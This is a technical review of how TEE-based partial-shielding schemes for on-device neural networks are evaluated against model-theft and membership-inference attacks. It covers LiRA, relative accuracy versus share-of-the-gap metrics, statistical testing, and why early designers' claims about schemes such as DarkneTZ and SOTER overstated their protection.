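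One threshold for all records fails because some records are harder than others. A typical picture of a ship may have a low loss whether or not the network trained on it, while an odd picture may have a high loss unless it did. Carlini and colleagues therefore built the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which judges each record separately. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without. For each model he converts the probability p of the correct answer into φ = log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads the values into a roughly bell-shaped curve. He fits one curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not, and computes

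Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here φ is the victim's value for the record, and N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A large Λ means the victim behaves like the models trained on the record.

The next table gives some of their results on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 78.0% | 0.0% |
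| Shadow models and a trained classifier | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Shadow models, applied only to unusual records | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The benchmark's confidence-based attack is of the second kind, a classifier trained on a shadow model's outputs. An accuracy of 75% or 80% from such an attack may therefore mean that it can identify almost nobody with confidence. The risk could also be much greater than this attack shows, because a stronger attack on the same weights might identify a quarter of the members. The benchmark's averages are not enough to tell whether either is true.

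The same measure also affects how full shielding should be assessed. The gap attack labels every correctly classified record a member, so its false-positive rate equals the victim's test accuracy, which is 61.69% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, and the attacker has no threshold to adjust to lower it. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found that existing label-only attacks were ineffective at low false-positive rates, and *OSLO* (2024) reports the same difficulty. Chaudhari and colleagues overcame it by planting records in the victim's training data, which the owner of a phone usually cannot do.

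Full shielding may therefore be close to its supposed floor if evaluators count only confident claims that a record was in the training data. If so, average accuracy understates the harm done by exposed weights, because it includes correct guesses that the label-only attacker could never rely on. The benchmark reports no true-positive rates, so it can't show whether this is the case.

### What recent work recommends

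Recent work on membership attacks has largely adopted the approach of Carlini and colleagues, who introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) builds on LiRA and attributes a large improvement over early attacks to setting a separate threshold for each record. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* calls LiRA the leading attack of its kind at extremely low false-positive rates, and chooses its thresholds to control that rate. It also suggests using the likelihood ratios to rank records by vulnerability across repeated training runs. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) also focuses on attacks against individual records.

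Applying this to partial shielding would take more computing but no new theory. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR, which takes roughly 26 hours on one machine at about six minutes per model. An evaluator would also have to apply the shielding scheme to each model and build a substitute from it. A version that needs less computing trains no models on the records under attack, and its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Small datasets are a greater obstacle. If UTKFace is split into four equal parts, the test has about 5,500 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only five or six false positives.

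Papers on shielding have been slow to move beyond accuracy as the measure of membership attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* as a precedent for their datasets and set-up, but still report average accuracy. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a different team from ShadowNet's, describe a later design in *TensorShield*. They too define the success of a membership attack as its accuracy and take full shielding as the lower limit.

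In TensorShield, that choice affects the design as well as the evaluation. The system decides which of the numbers passing between the TEE and the rest of the device it must disguise, and it may stop once the membership attack's accuracy is within, for example, one percentage point of its accuracy against full shielding. An attack that flagged 100 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members as members would have an accuracy of 50.45%. If its accuracy against full shielding were 50%, it would be within that tolerance, even though ten of every eleven people it flagged were in the training data.

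## Comparing scores with full shielding and with no shielding

An attack score means little unless it is compared with the same attacker's scores against full shielding and with no shielding. Against ResNet18 shielded by DarkneTZ, the substitute model that Zhang and colleagues built was 70.11% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 85.65% accurate on UTKFace. An attacker who could read no private weights reached 15.41% on CIFAR-100 and 45.41% on UTKFace. The exposed weights therefore added about 55 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 40 on UTKFace, so they helped the attacker more on CIFAR-100 even though the substitute was more accurate on UTKFace.

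### Building the two reference points

To get the full-shielding score, the evaluator withholds the weights that partial shielding exposes and keeps everything else the same for the attacker, including the public model and the number of queries.

The public model probably matters most. Suppose the full-shielding attacker started from random weights instead and learned nothing from a few hundred labels. He could then only guess, which scores 1% on CIFAR-100. DarkneTZ's 70.11% would be 70 times the full-shielding score, compared with four to five times when the attacker has the public model. Most of that seventyfold difference would come from the public model, which anyone can download.

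With no shielding, the attacker uses the victim itself as the substitute, so this score does not depend on the query budget. For membership inference, the attacker reads the victim's probabilities directly.

Neither score is a hard limit. The full-shielding score comes from one attack, and a better attack would raise it. A substitute model can also exceed the no-shielding score because training runs vary. Against SOTER, the substitute for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 reached 93.10%, two points above the score with no shielding.

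The way the company trains the victim can change both the full-shielding and no-shielding scores. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, report that differentially private training makes each query less useful to an attacker who sees only outputs. It also lowered accuracy by up to 35% for AlexNet on a time-series dataset, which would lower the no-shielding score as well. An evaluator therefore has to measure both scores again for every victim.

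### Relative accuracy and the share of the gap

There are two simple ways to combine the three scores. Zhang and colleagues use relative accuracy:

Relative accuracy = A_scheme / A_full

Here A_scheme is the attacker's score against the scheme and A_full is his score against full shielding. A value of 1 means that the exposed part gave him nothing. The alternative also uses the no-shielding score, A_none:

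Share of the gap recovered = (A_scheme − A_full) / (A_none − A_full)

This measure is 0% if the attacker does no better than against full shielding and 100% if he does as well as with no shielding. Zhang and colleagues do not report it, but you can calculate it from their published accuracies.

For ResNet18 behind DarkneTZ on CIFAR-100, the attacker's accuracy is 70.11%, compared with 15.41% under full shielding and 81.63% with no shielding. The relative accuracy is 70.11 / 15.41 = 4.55, and the share of the gap is (70.11 − 15.41) / (81.63 − 15.41) = 54.70 / 66.22, or 83%. On UTKFace, the relative accuracy is 85.65 / 45.41 = 1.89 and the share is 40.24 / 45.37, or 89%. The table covers all four datasets and includes the relative accuracy of an attacker who has the whole model.

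| Dataset | Full shielding | DarkneTZ | No shielding | Relative accuracy, DarkneTZ | Relative accuracy, no shielding | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.88% | 87.55% | 95.91% | 4.40 | 4.82 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.41% | 70.11% | 81.63% | 4.55 | 5.30 | 83% |
| STL10 | 21.66% | 86.03% | 87.45% | 3.97 | 4.04 | 98% |
| UTKFace | 45.41% | 85.65% | 90.78% | 1.89 | 2.00 | 89% |

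The dataset on which DarkneTZ protects best depends on the measure. By relative accuracy, it does far better on UTKFace than on any other dataset, and worst on CIFAR-100. By share of the gap, it does best on CIFAR-100. Relative accuracy is low on UTKFace because the full-shielding score is high. Attack accuracy can't exceed 100%, so relative accuracy on that dataset can't exceed 2.20 even if the scheme leaks everything.

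In a starker example, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a text model, on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The attacker scored 68.87% against full shielding and 85.05% with no shielding, so the relative accuracy of a complete theft is 1.23. TEESlice also averages 1.23 on the image tasks, a result Zhang and colleagues describe as comparable with full shielding.

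Relative accuracy also magnifies chance variation in the full-shielding score. The benchmark contains three runs of almost the same attack on ResNet18, in which the attacker trains a public ResNet18 on a small number of labels. One is the full-shielding attack. The other two are attacks on TEESlice that guess its architecture, one using the backbone alone and the other the original victim's architecture, which are both ResNet18 here. The labels come from slightly different victims, but none of the three attacks uses private weights.

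| Dataset | Full shielding | TEESlice, backbone alone | TEESlice, original architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.88% | 25.63% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.41% | 18.33% | 7.78% |
| STL10 | 21.66% | 32.77% | 32.86% |
| UTKFace | 45.41% | 50.86% | 51.63% |

The scores for each dataset differ by 6 to 11 points. On CIFAR-100, DarkneTZ's relative accuracy would be 9.0 if the full-shielding score came from the run that scored 7.78%, and 3.8 if it came from the run that scored 18.33%. The share of the gap would change only from 84% to 82%, because the distance between the two reference points is much larger than the error in the lower one.

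For membership inference, the usual full-shielding score is 50%, so relative accuracy can't exceed 2 and isn't comparable with the figures for theft. On ResNet18 and CIFAR-100, the confidence-based attack scored 81.10% against DarkneTZ and 82.75% with no shielding. Relative accuracy is only 1.62, but the attacker recovered 95% of the difference between the full-shielding and no-shielding scores. If the full-shielding attacker uses the gap attack, which would score about 69%, relative accuracy falls to 1.17 and the share recovered falls to 88%.

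### Averaging the ratios

Zhang and colleagues summarise each scheme by its average relative accuracy over three networks and four datasets. Their preprint gives the no-shielding average for model theft as 4.24 in the introduction, 4.26 in the text on the results, and 4.28 in the table. Recalculating it from the 12 pairs of accuracies in that table gives 4.29. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but they could matter to a reader comparing schemes to two decimal places. The expanded paper, *TEESlice*, adds two networks, which raises the average to 4.57.

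The choice of average matters more than these slips. Over the same 12 cases, mean accuracy is 84.2% with no shielding and 24.3% with full shielding, a ratio of 3.47. The average of the 12 ratios is higher because cases with a low full-shielding score dominate it. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the attacker scored 10.90% against full shielding, hardly better than guessing, and the no-shielding score was 8.5 times as high. For the same network on UTKFace, it was 1.9 times as high. The same schemes would look more dangerous on a benchmark with more datasets like CIFAR-10.

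### TEESlice's scores

TEESlice exposes only public weights, so attacks on it should score the same as attacks on a fully shielded network. The table gives substitute accuracy averaged over the five networks. The relative accuracies are averages of each network's ratio, while the shares are calculated from the averaged accuracies.

| Dataset | Full shielding | TEESlice | No shielding | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap |
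|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 91.2% | 1.77 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 10.2% | 72.6% | 0.82 | −5% |
| STL10 | 19.3% | 31.3% | 86.4% | 1.62 | 18% |
| UTKFace | 46.4% | 49.6% | 90.1% | 1.07 | 7% |
| All | 23.8% | 29.4% | 85.1% | 1.32 | 9% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative accuracy of 1.23 in the table and 1.24 in the text for the three networks in the main part of their paper.

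The attacker scores far lower against TEESlice than against an unshielded model. But he scores higher than against full shielding in 15 of the 20 cases, by as much as 16 points, and on average he recovers about 9% of the gap between full shielding and no shielding. This is probably again because the two attackers train substitutes with different architectures.

On CIFAR-100, an attacker who used only the backbone scored 17.2% on average, above the full-shielding score of 13.0%, so the negative share there does not mean that TEESlice protects better than full shielding. Evaluators should therefore try the same list of architectures against the scheme and against full shielding, and report the best substitute for each.

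The results for BART are closer. The table gives substitute accuracy on three text tasks. In SST-2, the task is to classify a film review as positive or negative, and in RTE, it is to determine whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Full shielding | TEESlice | No shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.92% | 50.92% | 92.55% |
| MRPC | 68.87% | 68.64% | 85.05% |
| RTE | 48.38% | 46.93% | 66.79% |

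All three tasks have two possible answers. The identical scores on SST-2 suggest that both substitutes gave the same single answer for every sentence. If so, neither attacker learned anything from his few queries, and the test doesn't show how the two would compare with enough queries to learn something.

### Larger query budgets

A larger query budget raises the full-shielding score but doesn't change the no-shielding score, so relative accuracy shrinks even if the scheme exposes the same weights. The next table illustrates this effect for ResNet18 protected by DarkneTZ on CIFAR-10. It keeps DarkneTZ's score at 87.55% and takes two higher full-shielding scores, at 250 and 4,000 queries, from Jagielski and colleagues' attack, which uses only the model's outputs.

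| Full-shielding score | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 19.88%, as in the benchmark | 4.40 | 89% |
| 53% | 1.65 | 81% |
| 87% | 1.01 | 6% |

The two set-ups are not equivalent, and an attacker with 4,000 queries would also score higher than 87.55% against DarkneTZ. But judging by the last row, DarkneTZ would seem to work almost perfectly, although it still exposes everything except the final layer. The share of the gap is also unreliable in that row, because the reference scores are only nine points apart and a two-point change in DarkneTZ's score would move the share by 22 percentage points.

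The low share is partly justified, however, because with thousands of queries the exposed weights mostly save the attacker effort. A scheme's score at one query budget is a poor guide to its score at others, so evaluators need to report scores at several budgets, including small ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared TEESlice with full shielding at 12 query budgets: 50, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000. The largest equals 60% of CIFAR-100's training set. At each budget they trained substitute models with the complete TEESlice architecture, with the backbone alone, and with the original victims' architectures. They then repeated the attacks against full shielding.

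Zhang and colleagues published the results as curves, without the underlying accuracies. They compared the two sets of curves with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = 0.81) and conclude that the accuracies do not differ. They also report that the backbone substitute did 1.0076 times as well against TEESlice as against full shielding, but give no margin of error. The expanded paper plots curves for four victim networks, compared with two in the main part of the earlier paper, and gives the same p-value.

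This comparison is better than the one in the main results because the attacker appears to use the same architectures on both sides. But it pools very different query budgets, and only the three smallest meet the benchmark's limit of under 1% of the training data. At 10,000 queries or more, an attacker can learn much of the task from the labels alone, so including the larger budgets would dilute any advantage at 100 queries.

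### Why p = 0.81 does not prove equality

In the Wilcoxon test, the evaluator subtracts the full-shielding score from the TEESlice score in each pair, then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. If there is no systematic difference between the scores, the ranks of the positive differences should add up to about as much as those of the negative ones. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one.

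A p-value of 0.81 therefore means that the results are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a difference of several points, and the p-value doesn't show how large that difference could be. A small or noisy experiment will usually give a high p-value whether or not there is a real difference. With only five pairs, this test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even if the attacker does better against the scheme all five times. An evaluator who treats "not significant" as "equal" is therefore more likely to declare a scheme safe if he tests fewer pairs.

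In the main results, the same test on the 20 pairs of TEESlice and full-shielding accuracies gives p of about 0.01, which would normally be evidence of a difference. The true p-value is probably higher because the pairs are not independent, since the networks share datasets and TEESlice uses the same backbone every time. The difference in architecture could also explain the result without any leak. Still, the same paper's data may or may not provide evidence of a difference, depending on which comparison the evaluator tests.

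An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference he would consider harmless. He then assumes that the true difference is at least Δ in one direction or the other, and needs data that rule this out. He usually tests separately whether the difference is below +Δ and above −Δ. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. An evaluator who worries only about leaks can drop the lower limit, because there is no harm in the attacker doing worse than under full shielding.

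Over the 20 cases, TEESlice's scores average 5.6 points above those for full shielding. If the cases were independent, the 90% interval would run from about 2.7 to 8.5 points. The main results would then pass an equivalence test with a margin of ten points but fail one with a margin of five, so the test can't be decided until a margin is stated.

A proper test would need the following:

- a margin chosen before the experiment, with a reason for its size;
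- the same list of substitute architectures, the same public model and the same budget on both sides;
- repeated training runs for each network and dataset, with different random starting points;
- a confidence interval for each budget, so that large budgets can't hide a difference at small ones.

The repeated runs would be most of the work. In the three near-identical attacks on ResNet18, the scores for a dataset have a standard deviation of about five points. With that much noise, the evaluator needs about 15 pairs of runs for the interval to fit within a three-point margin, even if the average difference is exactly zero. The benchmark seems to report one run per case. The margin could reasonably depend on the gap between the reference points. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, 5% of that gap is 3.3 points.

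A stated margin for accuracy loss lets a reader check each TEESlice model separately. Zhang and colleagues allow TEESlice to lose at most 1% of the original model's accuracy when they remove slices to make it smaller. They compare the finished models with the originals by another Wilcoxon test, leaving out AlexNet, and find no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.75). But five of the 16 published models lose more accuracy than the limit allows. The worst is ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, which drops from 81.00% to 76.53%. The average loss is only about a third of a percent because gains in other cases cancel most of the losses, so it doesn't reflect what a company that ships the ResNet34 model would lose.

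### The search for the cheapest configuration

Most of the older schemes have a setting for how much to shield. Zhang and colleagues asked how far each one has to be turned up before the attacker does no better than against full shielding. They define the best configuration C* as the cheapest one that meets a security requirement:

C* = argmin Cost(C), subject to |Risk(C) − Risk(full shielding)| < Δ

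Risk is the attacker's score on one of the benchmark's measures. These quantities are called Security and Utility, although a high value of either is bad.

Zhang and colleagues measure the share of the network's multiplications and additions that the TEE does. A convolution with c_in input channels, c_out output channels, k × k grids and an output of h × w positions takes 2 · c_in · k² · h · w · c_out operations. With 64 channels on each side, 3 × 3 grids and a 56 × 56 output, that is about 231 million. A final layer that turns 512 numbers into scores for 100 classes takes 102,400. If only the last layer is shielded, as in DarkneTZ, the TEE does almost none of the arithmetic.

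The count does not depend on the hardware. In a check on an Intel TEE platform, running time always rose with the share of arithmetic in the TEE, but not in proportion. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet18 as the original network, TEESlice does 3.8% of the arithmetic in the TEE. If only that arithmetic took time, TEESlice would run about 26 times as fast as a fully shielded network, but the measured speed-up was 8.3 times. The share of arithmetic leaves out the time spent moving data between the TEE and the GPU, which is 36% of TEESlice's running time.

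For DarkneTZ's and Serdab's approaches, the search shields one more layer or block at a time, starting from the output for DarkneTZ and from the input for Serdab. For Magnitude and SOTER, it tries eight fixed settings between 0 and 1. A result of 100% means that no partial setting passed, because 100% is full shielding.

| What the scheme shields | To stop model theft | To stop membership inference |
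|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 82.1% | 16.5% |
| Shallow layers | 94.9% | 68.5% |
| Largest weights | 90.6% | 56.1% |
| Random intermediate layers | 95.4% | 42.3% |

These are averages over AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 on the four datasets. TEESlice averages 4.95% for both attacks because its private slices stay the same size. In the expanded paper, which covers 20 cases, the deep-layer averages are 82.7% and 21.0%, and TEESlice's is 3.4%.

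The results are irregular, which the averages don't show. For deep layers, each cell below gives the share of arithmetic that must be shielded to stop theft, then the share that must be shielded to stop membership inference.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100%, 16% | 100%, 16% | 39%, 16% | 39%, 16% |
| ResNet18 | 100%, 24% | 100%, 24% | 100%, 24% | 37%, 24% |
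| VGG16 | 100%, 9% | 100%, 21% | 100%, 6% | 69%, 3% |

Eight of the 12 cases need full shielding to stop theft, three need less than 40%, and none needs an amount close to 82%. A company could not predict from these results how much shielding its own model needs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it would have to run the attacks on its own model and data at every setting.

### A margin without a number

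Zhang and colleagues never give Δ a value, and neither does the expanded paper. The 1% limit on TEESlice's loss of accuracy is a separate threshold. Without that value, nobody can reproduce the search exactly or tell how much its results depend on how strict the requirement is.

Judging by Magnitude's results for ResNet34, the margin for substitute accuracy was probably between 0.3 and 2.2 points. At Magnitude's lowest non-zero setting, which seems to put 5.22% of the arithmetic in the TEE, the substitute scored 45.87% on UTKFace, compared with 46.16% under full shielding, and the search accepted that setting. On CIFAR-10, the substitute scored 14.31% at the lowest setting and 12.07% under full shielding, and the search moved on to a setting that puts 20.35% of the arithmetic in the TEE.

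By that standard, TEESlice would fail in 17 of the 20 cases, 13 of them because the attacker did better than against full shielding. The results still list it as reaching the full-shielding level, apparently because of its design. Such a narrow margin would also be well within the noise. Scores for nearly the same attack on ResNet18 differed by 6 to 11 points, so a second run of the full-shielding attack could easily fall outside the margin around the first. Some of the 100% results may also come from noise, and a wider margin might have accepted settings with less shielding. The recommended settings would probably still fail, because their scores are mostly tens of points too high.

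The low figures for membership inference have a different weakness, because the search counts an attack that stops working as a sign of protection, even if the attack was just poor. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search for all seven of their measures, and the results for deep layers, averaged over the 20 cases, differ greatly between measures.

| Measure | Arithmetic needed in the TEE |
|---|---|
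| Substitute accuracy | 82.7% |
| Fidelity | 81.5% |
| Transfer rate | 93.4% |
| Confidence-based membership attack | 21.0% |
| Gradient-based membership attack | 15.0% |
| Generalization gap | 82.8% |
| Confidence gap | 95.0% |

Shielding the last few layers defeats both membership attacks, but the substitute still classifies the victim's training data better than new data until the TEE does most of the arithmetic. An attacker could exploit that difference with the gap attack, which needs no trained classifier. SOTER's results are an extreme example of the same problem. According to the search, shielding 0.1% of the arithmetic stops membership inference for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, but this is one of the cases where the benchmark's trained classifier did far worse than the gap attack would have.

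## Why early papers reported more protection than later tests found

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues attacked all five older schemes and found that they leaked nearly as much as an unshielded model. The schemes' designers had mostly reported scores close to those for full shielding. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the designers attacked different networks, gave the attacker different help and, in two cases, studied a different harm.

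### What the designers tested

The table summarises the five original evaluations. Hou and colleagues proposed Magnitude in 2022. The entry for their test is based on the description by Zhang and colleagues.

| Scheme | What the designers wanted to protect | Attack they ran | What the attacker started from | Result they reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Training data, and "model privacy" in general | Membership inference | The exposed layers, plus half of the dataset with members marked | Precision fell from 84.7% to 51.1% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 |
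| Serdab | The user's pictures, from a cloud provider | No attack on the model | Not applicable | Resemblance between each layer's output and the original picture |
| Magnitude | The model | An attack without public knowledge | No pretrained model and no public data | The scheme held against this attacker |
| SOTER | The weights, and the correctness of the GPU's results | Model theft | Artificial inputs and random values for unknown weights | Copies about as poor as under full shielding |
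| ShadowNet | The weights | Retraining a small network around the disguised weights | The disguised weights, copied and frozen | Lower accuracy than with random frozen weights |

Mo and colleagues tested a well-informed attacker, who could see the output of every exposed layer and trained a classifier on 25,000 of the victim's own training images and 5,000 other images, all labelled as members or non-members. They measured the attack's precision, the share of records classified as members that really were members. Putting only the final layer in the TEE reduced precision to between 50.0% and 51.1% for all six combinations of network and dataset. Shielding the first layers instead made no significant difference. They concluded that hiding a single layer could provide "reliable model privacy", but they did not test whether an attacker could steal the model.

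The fall to 50% probably reflects a weakness in the attack. The device still shows the user the predicted class, so an attacker can run the gap attack, which calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. AlexNet classified 97.0% of its training images and 43.9% of its test images correctly. With equal numbers of training and test images, the gap attack's precision would be 97.0 / (97.0 + 43.9), or 69%. The gap attack would work equally well against full shielding, so no way of dividing the network could have reduced a competent attacker's precision to 51%.

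The same calculation casts doubt on the results for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. With no shielding, the attacker's precision on the three networks tested was between 54.2% and 56.7%. If the test again used equal numbers of members and non-members, the gap attack would have reached between 53.4% and 56.1% on the same networks. The attacker therefore gained almost nothing from the weights even before Mo and colleagues hid any of them, so these networks could not show whether the shielding worked.

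Elgamal and Nahrstedt designed Serdab to protect the user's video. The re-test measured its resistance to model theft, which they had not claimed. In 2022, a year before the re-test, Shen and colleagues described Serdab's aim as unrelated to keeping the model confidential.

Zhang and colleagues were also inconsistent in choosing Serdab. They set aside three other designs, including Slalom, because those could not defend a model against theft, and the same reason would have excluded Serdab. Their list of papers that aim to limit an attacker to what he could learn from labels alone includes those on DarkneTZ, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet, but not the one on Serdab. Their result is still useful to a company considering shielding early layers to protect a model, but it isn't evidence that Elgamal and Nahrstedt overstated anything.

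Shen and colleagues, who designed SOTER, made the strongest claim and ran the most complete theft test. They claimed semantic security, a term from cryptography meaning that an attacker who sees only the disguised version can't feasibly learn anything significant about the original. They attacked VGG19, an image classifier, and a Transformer that translates text. The attacker sent each model artificial inputs numbering 10% of its training examples and trained a substitute on the answers. Substitutes trained against SOTER did about as well as those trained against eNNclave, an earlier scheme that exposes only public weights.

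Their test also included a control, AegisDNN, another earlier scheme that leaves its exposed layers undisguised. The substitute's accuracy rose sharply as AegisDNN exposed more layers, which shows that the attack could exploit undisguised layers. However, the plotted accuracies for VGG19 start at about 50%, so the attacker seems to have made a fairly good copy even against full shielding, which left less room for SOTER to look worse than full shielding.

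Sun and colleagues supported ShadowNet's security with the theorem and small experiment described earlier, and with a count of parameters. In their example, a layer has 64 filters, and ShadowNet exposes 76 disguised ones. The original block has 1,984 trainable parameters. An attacker who reuses the disguised filters has to train 5,120, because he must add a layer that converts the 76 outputs back into 64. They conjecture from this that reusing the disguised weights gives him no advantage.

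That count treats every number in the converting layer as unknown. But in ShadowNet, the TEE computes each of the 64 outputs by subtracting one exposed result from another and rescaling the difference. Only two of the 76 numbers behind each output are therefore nonzero, and those two differ only in sign. An attacker who has read the ShadowNet paper has much less to work out than Sun and colleagues counted.

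Their experiment also counted no queries, although their conjecture is about how many queries an attacker needs. It compared accuracy after equal amounts of training on CIFAR-10. The formal statement of the conjecture also contains a mistake. They write that q′, the number of queries needed against ShadowNet, is of the order of O(q), where q is the number needed under full shielding. In standard notation that is an upper limit, so an attack that needed a single query would satisfy it. They presumably meant that q′ is at least of the same order as q.

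### The re-test for model theft

Zhang and colleagues configured each scheme as its designers recommended and attacked it with the benchmark's three-phase procedure. The table covers the 12 cases in the main part of their paper (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, each on four datasets). The relative accuracies are copied from the paper. The other two columns are calculated from its published accuracies, using the average scores for the share of the gap.

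| Scheme | What the TEE held | Average substitute accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | Everything | 24.3% | 1.00 | 0% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, and the multipliers | 73.1% | 3.76 | 82% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 76.0% | 3.91 | 86% |
| DarkneTZ | The final layer | 78.3% | 3.92 | 90% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers, and the secrets behind the disguise | 78.2% | 4.28 | 90% |
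| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.8% | 4.03 | 91% |
| No shielding | Nothing | 84.2% | 4.28 | 100% |

ShadowNet's relative accuracy of 4.28 doesn't match the accuracies printed above it. The average of the 12 ratios is 3.98, and the same calculation reproduces the figures for the other four schemes. The printed value is the same as the value for no shielding, so a reader might conclude that ShadowNet protected nothing. With the corrected value, ShadowNet falls between DarkneTZ and Serdab.

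The two AlexNet results that lower ShadowNet's average, 35.98% on STL10 and 73.93% on UTKFace, may come from poor training runs. The substitutes built against ShadowNet average 86.0% accuracy on ResNet18 and VGG16 alone, compared with 87.9% without shielding.

SOTER's apparent lead also depends on AlexNet. Without it, the averages are 79.7% for Magnitude, 81.7% for SOTER, 82.2% for DarkneTZ, 85.5% for Serdab and 86.0% for ShadowNet. SOTER hides layers at random, so another draw could change its score. The differences between the five schemes are therefore much less certain than the gap between all five and full shielding. Even if a company had known in advance which scheme would do best for each network and dataset, an attacker would have done about 3.5 times as well as against full shielding.

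To attack ShadowNet, the attacker first had to undo its obfuscation of the weights. Zhang and colleagues report that he recovered 95% of the obfuscated weights, meaning that he returned 95% of the shuffled filters to their original positions by matching them to the public model. Fine-tuning had changed the filters so little that most still resembled the public filters they came from more than any other filter.

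### Weighing the explanations

Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the designers' attacks alongside their own and change one condition at a time, so the evidence for each possible cause is indirect. The causes also matter to different degrees for different schemes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to public knowledge. They argue that DarkneTZ and Magnitude looked safe because the attackers in those papers had no pretrained model or public data. This is plausible for Magnitude, which hides only the largest 1% of the weights. A substitute with random numbers in their place would probably work badly, but a public model supplies values close to the true ones. Public weights can also replace the parts that Serdab and SOTER hide, and they made it possible to undo ShadowNet's disguise.

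Public weights explain very little for DarkneTZ. It hides the final layer, which a company normally replaces when it fine-tunes a network for its own classes, so the public model has no matching layer. The attacker copies everything else from the device and trains a new final layer on the victim's answers, which he could have done in 2020 without any public model. Mo and colleagues missed this leak because they tested only for membership inference, not because their attacker lacked data, since he had half of the training set.

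The victim networks in the early papers also had no public model behind them that an attacker could usefully start from. Sun and colleagues attacked a small network that they had trained themselves. Mo and colleagues used networks trained for 164 passes through CIFAR-100 or 300 passes through Tiny ImageNet, apparently from scratch. The VGG19 that Shen and colleagues attacked seems to have been an openly released model. An attacker with access to public weights could have downloaded that victim, so Shen and colleagues had to give the attacker random weights for the test to mean anything. Commercial networks are usually private variations on public ones, and none of the three papers tested such a network, so their choice of victim was less realistic than their choice of attacker.

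Too few queries or too little training is a weaker explanation. Relative to the size of the training set, SOTER's attacker had more than ten times as many queries as the benchmark's attacker, and he trained his substitute until it stopped improving, which took up to 150 passes for VGG19. But his inputs were artificial, and his substitute was the smaller VGG13, so at least six of VGG19's layers had no counterpart in it. The benchmark's attacker did better with fewer queries because he started from a nearly complete network.

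The lack of an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, probably matters most for the two schemes that disguise their weights. SOTER multiplies all the weights in an exposed layer by one secret number μ. Two weights w₁ and w₂ become μw₁ and μw₂, and their ratio is unchanged:

μw₁ / μw₂ = w₁ / w₂

Anyone who reads the layer therefore knows every weight in it up to a single shared factor, μ. That is significant information, so SOTER is not semantically secure, regardless of how well any attack performs. In their security analysis, Shen and colleagues argued that an attacker can't find μ, but they did not consider how much an attacker could do without it. Their theft test, as they describe it, included no attempt to estimate μ or cancel it out.

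ShadowNet's test had the same gap, because its attacker never tried to remove the disguise. The 95% recovery rate shows that an attacker can remove it, at least for a victim with a public ancestor.

Relying on a single metric misled readers mainly about DarkneTZ, where a membership score was used as a measure of the whole model's privacy. It can't explain why Shen and colleagues found little leakage from SOTER, because they measured substitute accuracy, the same metric used in the re-test.

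The use of one recommended configuration explains even less of the difference. Mo and colleagues moved layers into the TEE one at a time from either end of the network, and Shen and colleagues varied the exposed share of SOTER from 0 to 1. The recommended settings looked safe because the attacks were weak and scored low at most settings. Once shielding one layer had reduced their attack to guessing, Mo and colleagues had no reason to shield a second. A better attack would have shown that the recommended setting shielded too little. Zhang and colleagues later found that most networks needed nearly complete shielding to stop theft.

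Unlike the other causes, fine-tuning explains the leak itself rather than why the designers missed it. Zhang and colleagues argue that it spreads private information through every layer before the company divides the network. Their own design, TEESlice, comes close to a controlled test of this. The attacker had the same public model and budget as against the other five schemes, but TEESlice's exposed weights had never been trained on private data. The attacker's substitute model averaged 29.1% accuracy over the 12 cases, compared with at least 73.1% against the other schemes. TEESlice also changes the architecture, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 44-point difference.

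The results for DarkneTZ and Serdab support the same explanation. DarkneTZ hides the last layer and Serdab hides the first four, yet the attacker recovered about 90% of the gap against each. The information he needed was evidently not confined to either end of the network, as the early designers had assumed. Mo and colleagues reasoned that late layers learn the features specific to the task, and Sun and colleagues cited similar research when they suggested a faster version of ShadowNet that would disguise only the most sensitive layers. That reasoning may identify the layers that hold most of the membership information, but it doesn't identify layers that an attacker must have.

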